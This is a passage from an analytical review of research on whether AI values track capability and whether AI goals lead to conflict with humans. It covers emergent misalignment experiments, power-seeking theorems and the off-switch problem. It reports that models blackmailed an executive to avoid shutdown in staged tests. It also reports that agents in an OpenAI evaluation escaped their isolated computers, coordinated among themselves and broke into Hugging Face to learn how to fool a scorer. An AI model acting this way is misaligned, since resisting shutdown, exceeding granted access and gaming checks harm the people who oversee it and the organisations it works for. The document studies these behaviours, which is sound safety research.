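Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance avoids this problem, but it may be hard to maintain. A hospital could let AI decide who gets a liver transplant, a bank could let it decide who gets a loan, and a ministry could let it decide whose benefits to stop. Each decision is a task, but such decisions together make up a good part of governing. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) discuss theories that people's loss of control over decisions becomes permanent past a certain threshold, because they no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take it back. Researchers have no widely accepted way to track this loss.

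Wang's position has a different difficulty. In the same post, he said it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, humans can avoid a handover only by not building such a machine, but Meta set up a laboratory in 2025 to build superintelligence.

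## Do ability and values vary independently in trained models?

Anyone deciding how much to leave to AI needs to know whether its values will hold as it becomes more capable. If ability and values vary independently, developers have to get the values right as a separate task, rather than count on good values to come with intelligence. Researchers can test this in language models by changing a model's values and measuring its abilities, or by comparing the values of weaker and stronger models.

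Such experiments are evidence about what today's training methods tend to produce, not about which minds are possible. Researchers also have to infer a model's values from what it writes and chooses, and much of the disagreement is about how far to trust those inferences.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o by giving the finished model extra training on a narrow set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. Nature published Betley and colleagues' work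 in 2026.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car repair. They then asked each copy 44 questions on a wide range of topics and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance writing and design. A copy trained on bad car-repair advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

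Wang and colleagues got similar results from a reasoning model, o3-mini, using only reinforcement learning. A grader gave the model high scores for wrong answers without showing it any examples of them. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on an idea of bad conduct the model already had.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model's values are independent of one another, since the researchers trained a single bad habit and a whole set of others came with it. A developer can't assume that values can be changed one at a time. But the same experiments suggest that a model can lose good values without losing ability. Wang and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues, in which fairly small models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of their answers remained coherent.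 Coherence is a weak measure of ability, because a completely wrong answer can be coherent. Still, a model that could explain clearly and sensibly how to defraud someone had kept its command of language and its knowledge of the world.

The change was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. So few examples can't have taught the model much that was new, which suggests that training had changed which of its existing tendencies the model showed.

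A defender of Melanie Mitchell could reply that the researchers trained the models to do bad work, and that bad work and bad values went together, as she would expect. The educational version of the experiment makes this less convincing, because training on equally insecure code meant for a class did not change the model's other answers. The difference seems to have come from what the code implied about whoever was supplying it.

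### Characters learned from text

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for an explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into a very large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was on the 44 questions, before and after the harmful training.
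2. They picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model, and weakened it in the misaligned ones, to see which features made a difference to the answers.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful was usually most active on ordinary text that quoted morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. The misaligned o3-mini sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

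This fits the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah set out for Anthropic in 2026. In this theory, a network that learns to predict human text learns to imitate the many characters in it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A character who secretly adds a security flaw to a stranger's program is probably unkind in other ways, but a teacher who adds one as a demonstration may not be.

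If the theory is right, a model's values cluster because human traits do, at least in writing. But the network can draw on its knowledge whichever character it plays. Ability and values would therefore be separable across all the characters people have written about, including saints, poisoners and the paperclip maximizer.

### Distance from the training examples

Other researchers think the idea of an evil persona makes emergent misalignment sound stranger and more uniform than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far of where it shows up. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that harmful behavior spreads from the training examples to questions the model already treated as similar.

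A network turns each question into a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues took these lists from the model before any harmful training, and averaged the ones for the training questions to get a central point c. For any new question with the list a, they measured the distance

d = 1 − (a · c) / (|a| |c|)

This distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, if c is the two-number list (3, 4), a question at (4, 3) has a distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04, and a question at (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

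They then trained six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, in twelve combinations of model and training data. Another model scored the answers to 822 questions for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil the farther the question was from the training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In the models without the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07. So one can partly predict, before the harmful training, which questions a model will give evil answers to.

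The format of the examples mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the effect shrank by about half on average. In their models, bad medical advice and bad financial advice produced very similar internal changes, while insecure code produced a completely different one. Blocking the insecure-code change in a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 4 to 15 percent.

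These results show that no single evil setting explains every case, but they don't rule out personas. Li and colleagues compared their trained models with ordinary models that they had told to be evil, and found that distance did not predict evil answers in the ordinary models. That holds on average, with a correlation of −0.08 across four models, but the models varied widely. The correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, practically the same as after harmful training, and +0.69 in Gemma. A persona could also come out more strongly on some questions than on others.

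The figure of −0.73 also makes the theory look somewhat better supported than it is, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to twenty questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest. They did not test reinforcement learning, which developers rely on for their most capable systems.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported compatible results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In most of their runs, the better a model learned its narrow set of harmful examples, the worse it behaved elsewhere. They varied the pace of training to look for a model that had learned to give bad financial advice equally well but behaved much better on other subjects, and found none. They could also use the model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict between 20 and 50 percent of the variation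 in how harmless its answers would be afterward.

One of their results is hard to explain with the persona theory. They trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, so part of the effect may be forgetting, in which any further training weakens the earlier safety training. If so, a model's good conduct is less closely tied to its abilities than either explanation implies, because developers can weaken it without teaching the model anything bad.

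### Preferences in larger models

Fine-tuning experiments change a model's values while keeping its ability roughly fixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did something closer to the reverse and compared the preferences of 23 models that differed greatly in ability. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which event it would prefer, and repeated the question with the order swapped.

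To find out whether the choices added up to anything, they fitted a model from psychology in which each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x). The chance of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of one half, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. An agent that answered at random, or went round in circles, would fit this formula badly.

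Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger models' preferences were mostly consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sets of three events that the researchers checked formed a loop, in which the model preferred the first event to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

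The models had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. The researchers inferred from GPT-4o's many choices between numbers of lives that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny ranking people by country if asked directly. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later, but most were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

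Consistency alone is weak evidence for or against separability. A paperclip maximizer would have extremely consistent preferences, and Bostrom would expect a more intelligent agent to contradict itself less, whatever it wanted. The finding that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable is more relevant. We would not expect that if ability and values were completely independent in real models.

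However, the models had much in common besides ability. Their developers had trained them on overlapping text, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably why their values converged. Companies also sell their models to similar customers and train them to refuse similar requests. Testing whether intelligence itself makes values converge would require training equally large models on different text. The values these models converged on, such as how much they valued an American life, were also not especially wise, which suggests that greater ability was not leading them toward moral truth.

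### Whether stated preferences guide behavior

A model that picks A over B in a questionnaire may not care about either. Critics have asked whether the model would give the same answers if the question were changed, and whether those answers have any effect on what it does.

Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of two options, which is a fairly mild change. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a tougher test, which rewrites a choice between two medical programs to see whether the framing alone changes the answer. People often fail such tests. Language models can be sensitive to much smaller changes. When Li and colleagues added a few random fragments of text to the end of a question, leaving its meaning almost unchanged, the evil scores of their misaligned models varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. Those models had been deliberately damaged, so ordinary ones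 may be steadier, but a single answer from a model is still poor evidence of a lasting value.

Models can also be inconsistent when asked about amounts of money. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, checked whether models respect such relations when they estimate what a person would pay, and concluded that no single set of values could faithfully summarize the answers. The test covered models' judgments of other people's preferences, so it doesn't refute a claim about the models' own, but it does show that a model can give individually sensible answers that don't fit a consistent scale.

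Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their behavior. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models and confirmed that the choices were consistent, since a ranking fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94 percent of the rest. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told it that the work was for a competition, and that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

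| What the researchers varied | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An urgent appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could have done better work, since they did so when simply asked to try harder. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent ranking of outcomes is not evidence that it will act on that ranking.

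This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the ten-to-one exchange rate as a guide to what a model would do. But the experiment uses a narrow definition of acting on a value. A conscientious translator with views about charities would still do the same job whichever charity the client supported. The last row of the table also shows that some values did affect the work. When winning would have funded something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. Safety training had probably taught them to avoid such causes, so the values that affected their work were the ones developers had instilled on purpose.

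Studies of what models choose, rather than what they say they prefer, support the same conclusion. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work that found only moderate consistency in such choices, and other work in which different models professed nearly identical values but often didn't act in line with them. The convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore be partly a convergence in how models talk.

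### Good and bad stories about AI

The cleanest test of separability so far trained models from scratch and varied only what their training text said about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on a lot of text about treacherous machines makes the model itself more treacherous. The researchers built four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced difficult situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

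The researchers then gave each version a set of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The artificial documents covered situations from only some of the scenarios, so that the researchers could test whether any effect carried over to the others.

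| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it lowered the average score on seven standard tests by at most four percentage points. The models were the same size, had nearly the same ability, and were trained on nearly the same text, yet one chose the misaligned action five times as often as another.

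The benefit lasted after the researchers went on to train all four versions to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after this training, so the harm from that text had disappeared. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily remove a kind of behavior that the model has already learned to represent clearly.

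The persona selection model can easily explain the main result, since a model trained on text about trustworthy AIs has a trustworthy character to play. It can also explain the reversal, if models can more easily avoid playing an untrustworthy character when it has been described in detail. Because the theory could explain either outcome, the one that occurred is only weak evidence for it.

The experiment is good but limited evidence that ability and values can be separated. It shows that developers can change a model's choices a great deal while hardly changing its ability. It is weaker evidence about exotic goals, because every document was about an AI that behaved well or badly in terms people would recognize. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. A model might pick the honest option because it has learned what an AI in such a story is supposed to do,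 then do something else when working on a real computer with a deadline.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this gap between training and use is central to the problem. In his September 2026 essay about it, *An Alien Mind*, he distinguishes two things people mean by alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, which includes following instructions and working out what people want. Value alignment is whether it holds a set of general principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it faces a new situation.

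Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list. An AI with only the narrowest goal alignment might remove patients who are slow to answer letters. One with good values would understand that the hospital wants to treat people sooner, and would refuse an administrator's order to drop the sickest. Pachocki admits that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment is blurry, because anyone who really cares about achieving a goal has to think about why somebody set it. He thinks value alignment is the one that matters in the long run.

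He doesn't think developers can expect an AI to hold human principles by default, or to extend them to new cases as a person would, because its intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process. Developers repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and the result is "grown more than designed." Heylighen would answer that models learn from human text and absorb values along with it, even if the training process isn't human. The experiments partly support both views. Models do pick up recognizably human values, but training on a few thousand examples of bad code can turn those values in a direction no human apprentice would take.

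Pachocki describes two ways of training a model to behave well and sees a weakness in each. In one, developers use reinforcement learning, with another AI rewarding the model according to how well its actions follow a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on how many situations the training covers and how the model generalizes to others. His example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other rules.

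The alternative is to draw on what the model learned from human text, either by adding suitable documents, as Tice and colleagues did, or by steering it toward a well-behaved character, as the persona selection model suggests. Pachocki objects that good values acquired this way may not survive if developers then train the model intensively on very hard objectives. The model can learn motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound principled but it adjusts them to permit whatever achieves the goal. People do this too, which supports the comparison with humans but is not reassuring.

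He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model, but he gives no details. His essay contains little data, so readers have to take much of it on trust. But he has seen unpublished results, and as head of research at a company that sells AI, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how poorly anyone can control it.

Pachocki also says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. He attributes the improvement to advances in alignment that OpenAI had long been working on, though someone who believes that intelligence brings good values might cite it as support. He warns that progress in alignment may not keep ahead of progress in intelligence.

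### How human-like an AI has to be

Pachocki thinks AI minds are alien, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such minds would be dangerous. They expect current methods to produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. They think a superintelligence with such drives would most prefer a world that is worthless to us, and would be able to bring it about. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith questions whether AI minds will be that strange and whether strangeness would make them dangerous. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself in it.

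On strangeness, he points out a difference between AI training and evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare. Evolution could not have made our ancestors want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early on, from human text, so it already has those concepts when later training shapes its motives. Knowing a concept makes a model more likely to care about it, though it doesn't guarantee that.

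Carlsmith also thinks pessimists weigh the evidence unfairly. They treat each episode of bizarre behavior as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many days when models behave normally as a sign that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done it for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had been taught. He has not yet seen a model go rogue to pursue a truly alien long-term goal. He still finds it quite plausible that models' underlying motives are strange.

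Carlsmith's main argument is that an AI with strange motives might be safe enough. An AI that we allowed to run the universe would need almost exactly the right values, because small errors would grow as it pursued them to the limit. But people can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to take rogue actions, like copying itself to another computer or resisting correction. This AI needs a dependable aversion to such actions, but it doesn't need to share our hopes for the distant future. Its idea of honesty could differ from ours in odd cases as long as it behaved safely in the cases that actually came up. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which people find reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes that no person would make.

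The comparison is helpful but limited, because an image classifier doesn't search for the pictures that will fool it. An AI with a hard goal may search through a huge number of plans, and if its aversion to breaking rules fails to cover some of them, one of those may work best. Carlsmith recognizes this problem. He also concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new situation, and that relying on such an AI to refuse power seems extremely dangerous. He hopes to rely on such refusals only briefly, with AIs that are not yet overwhelmingly capable, while they help find a better approach.

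How closely an AI's values have to resemble ours depends on what people ask it to do. The more freely it acts and the harder its goals, the closer the resemblance has to be in cases nobody thought to test.

### A test that would settle it

Pachocki and Carlsmith disagree less about what models are like now than about what heavy training on hard goals will do to them. The decisive question is whether values learned from human text survive that training, and no published experiment answers it. Tice and colleagues showed that such values survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, but that training used sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, and did not push the model to achieve anything difficult. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the question by studying a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers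 to their 44 questions, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

A better experiment would start with two equally able models, only one of which had been trained on many accounts of trustworthy AIs. Researchers would then train both by reinforcement learning on long, difficult tasks where dishonest methods sometimes earned a higher score. At regular intervals, they would measure how each model behaved during real work, including when it had no sign of being watched. A second pair would get the same training, except that dishonest methods would never earn a higher score. This would test whether good values erode as ability grows or only when cheating is rewarded.

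Measurements of a model's values would have to distinguish a model that had kept its values from one that had only learned to hide its dishonesty, and the two could look alike. Developers now depend heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but Pachocki says that they can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

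If the difference between the two models lasted while both became far more capable, ability and values would be independent in the way that matters to developers, who could choose good values and expect to keep them. If the difference disappeared because both models became honest, even where cheating was rewarded, that would be the best evidence yet that intelligence improves a mind's values. If it disappeared because both learned to cheat, ability and values would not be independent in practice, since hard training would have led to the same values from either starting point. The case for expecting danger would then be stronger than if Bostrom had been right that the two are independent.

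## Do different goals lead to conflict?

An AI like Bostrom's sand counter could have values very unlike ours and still leave us alone. People who expect conflict anyway mostly do so because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means.

### The same means for almost any end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a chess-playing robot that cared only about winning would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to break into other computers, copy itself and gather resources. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom (2012) similarly expects a wide range of intelligent agents to want to survive, keep their final goals, think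 better, develop better technology and acquire resources.

Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Heylighen doubts that an agent with one fixed goal could plan well enough to act on it, while Hendrycks expects competition to spread such behavior even among AIs that never planned it. If an AI can plan, its pursuit of better technology need not harm us. Conflict would come from its pursuit of resources, which we also use, and of survival, because people control the off switch.

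### An agent that can switch itself off

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the agent to stay on, so staying on is best three times in four. With 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, staying on would be best 99 times in 100.

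The result depends on how we draw the values:

| How we draw the agent's goals | How often staying on is best |
|---|---|
| All four values are independent, between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| The agent values the three "on" outcomes equally | 50% |
| Being off has a value between 0 and 2 | 37.5% |
| Values are as in the first row, but staying on means defying people, which costs the agent 0.5 | 27% |

The agent in the second row doesn't care which of its available actions it takes. The agent in the third row has been trained to be more willing to be off, though it sometimes still prefers to be on. The agent in the fourth row dislikes resisting people but will do it for a large enough gain. None of these agents is less intelligent than the others. To predict what a real AI would do, we need to know which row it resembles, and we can't learn that from the mathematics.

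### What Turner and colleagues proved

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of the first row in 2021. Thorstad explains it with one of their examples, in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. Each room lets the agent keep moving between states, and the right-hand room allows slightly more patterns of movement than the left. Shutting down allows only one pattern, staying shut down.

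The theorem applies to any set of rewards, random or not, and concerns all the ways of shuffling them among the states. If one choice offers all the options another does, apart from their labels, and more besides, then at least as many shufflings favor the first choice as the second. In our four-outcome example, there are 24 ways to shuffle four different values, and only six put the highest value on "off". Turner and colleagues concluded that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps options open and so tends to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, but didn't prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

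Thorstad accepts the theorem but thinks it gives little support to the fear of catastrophe, partly because its definition of "power" is so broad. An agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense.

Another problem comes from a trick Thorstad calls Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If our agent could choose among nine dreams or three outcomes in the world, then by the same counting we would expect it to choose Dreamland three times in four. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong because any sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then counting outcomes is not a reliable way to predict what an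 agent will do.

A defender of the theorem could reply that most goals worth giving an AI concern the outside world, where staying on makes a difference, while all the dreams are equally useless. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the AI's goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

Thorstad's best objection is to the shuffling of values. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, a crime gets the highest value. Nobody would conclude that he is probably a criminal or that he is lucky not to be one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and neither does an AI's training.

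However, training may not determine how much an agent values shutdown. Clark cites a 2023 paper in which Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider all the goals that would have produced the behavior an agent showed in training. They argue that an agent with a goal from that set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to the real problem, because developers can reward good behavior in the cases they test but can't check what the agent would want in other cases.

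### How much follows from ignorance

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what we should expect of an agent if we knew only that it was rational and had randomly chosen desires. According to Clark, Gallow found that such an agent would be biased toward keeping its desires and toward choices that leave it more options later. He found no such bias toward survival, and thought there was at most a 50% chance that the agent would promote its own survival. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

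Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that any set of goals is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one situation offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also expands the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will run at least a small risk to get it.

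Survival seems to qualify, because an agent that stays on could always do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. Tarsney notes that this requires some idealization. People who ordered a shutdown will react if the machine is still running, so doing nothing may not lead to the same result.

Most real choices give an agent more of one ability and less of another, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can settle all such choices. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets an agent rule out any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the first position because it expects 1 from it and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the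 rest at 0, prefers the second because it expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

The difficulty disappears as power approaches its limit, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about whatever outcome it chose with near certainty. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most informative about an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less informative about one in a world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky. So the argument for rivalry depends heavily on how far ahead of everyone else a single AI could get.

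Turner and colleagues therefore support the claim that, if we treat all arrangements of rewards alike, keeping options open is usually best. Gallow supports a few weak biases. Tarsney supports a real tendency to seek power, which becomes strong only near the extreme. None of them shows that an AI trained by current methods would try to disempower humanity. But Tarsney points out that a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

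### Power that others lose

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and they are so meek that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes something to fight over when people want different toppings and won't give way.

Control over an AI may be a special case, because the AI and its overseers could want the same outcome and still compete for control. Clark argues that if an AI treats its goal as settled and sees nothing to gain from correction, humans' ability to override it is a constant risk to almost any goal. The AI might respond by removing the humans, but it might also obey, make itself indispensable or influence the people in charge. Even an AI that correctly aimed at human welfare would have some reason to influence them. If 1,000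 people out of eight billion can override it, manipulating them affects only one person in eight million, so any harm to them would carry little weight in a goal that adds up everyone's welfare.

Clark's argument doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure what its goal should be, a case that Stuart Russell and his colleagues have studied. Suppose such an AI has a plan that it thinks has an 80 percent chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. By its own estimate, going ahead would do 4 units of good on average. If it first lets a person who can tell whether the plan is harmful block it if it is, the average rises to 8, so the AI has a reason to want its off switch to work. That reason weakens as the AI becomes surer of its goal or trusts human judgment less.

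### Blackmail in a made-up company

In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, looked for this kind of conflict in 16 real models from several developers. They tested for what they called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately harms the organization it works for. In the best-known test, the model managed email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Emails it read showed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

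Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Blackmail almost disappeared when nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans suited its goal. Many models still used blackmail when their planned replacement shared their goal, so loyalty to the assigned goal can't fully explain the behavior.

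Critics said the scene was contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had put the affair and the shutdown side by side in the emails and left the model few other ways to respond. A model trained on many thrillers might simply have continued the plot. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. We wouldn't expect that difference from a model that was just continuing a story, though what a model writes about its beliefs is imperfect evidence of them.

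The rates measure how those models behaved in one extreme situation, not how often an AI would blackmail its employer. The researchers knew of no such case in actual use, and companies have since replaced all of these models. The tests do show that giving a model an ordinary goal and a threat to it can be enough to produce a conflict that no one asked for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An unscripted incident happened at OpenAI a year later, in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran a very large number of agents, each meant to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access. Some found a way out, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol.

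OpenAI let outsiders study the agents' written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

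The agents had already worked out how to cheat to get the right answers. But they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They did not check its work in detail, and an agent could have several reasons:

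| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. The table mostly supports that reading, since the agents went to extreme lengths to pass a test people had given them. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the same investigation, adds that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer.

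Not all of the agents' behavior can be explained as taking an assigned task too far. Some ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer behaved. OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access, information and credentials for what they called the "swarm" or "collective." This looks like the beginning of a group interest that nobody assigned. But that interest was still mainly in cheating on the test, so the incident is not enough to support the view of Mallen, a researcher quoted by Gizmodo, that AI is becoming "more like a second intelligent species" than a tool that follows instructions.

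The incident is better evidence for instrumental convergence than for rival final goals. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot breaks into other machines to win at chess. Similarly, these agents broke into Hugging Face to pass an exam, even though they had nothing against the company.

Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six considered alerting a human, and none tried. Thorstad is right that an agent with other values may refuse to seek power, but these agents' other values were usually too weak to stop them. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses with customers. In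 a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise the infrastructure.

### Why rivals fight when they could bargain

Even if an AI has lasting goals of its own and needs resources that people also want, it doesn't have to fight for them. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is puzzling because it destroys things both sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a deal that both would prefer to war.

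Humans and an AI might both want the same supply of energy, worth 100 a year. If they fight, the AI has a 30 percent chance of taking it all, and each side loses the equivalent of 10 by fighting. The AI can therefore expect 20 from a fight, and humans can expect 60. Any agreement that gives the AI between 20 and 40, and humans the rest, is better for both than fighting.

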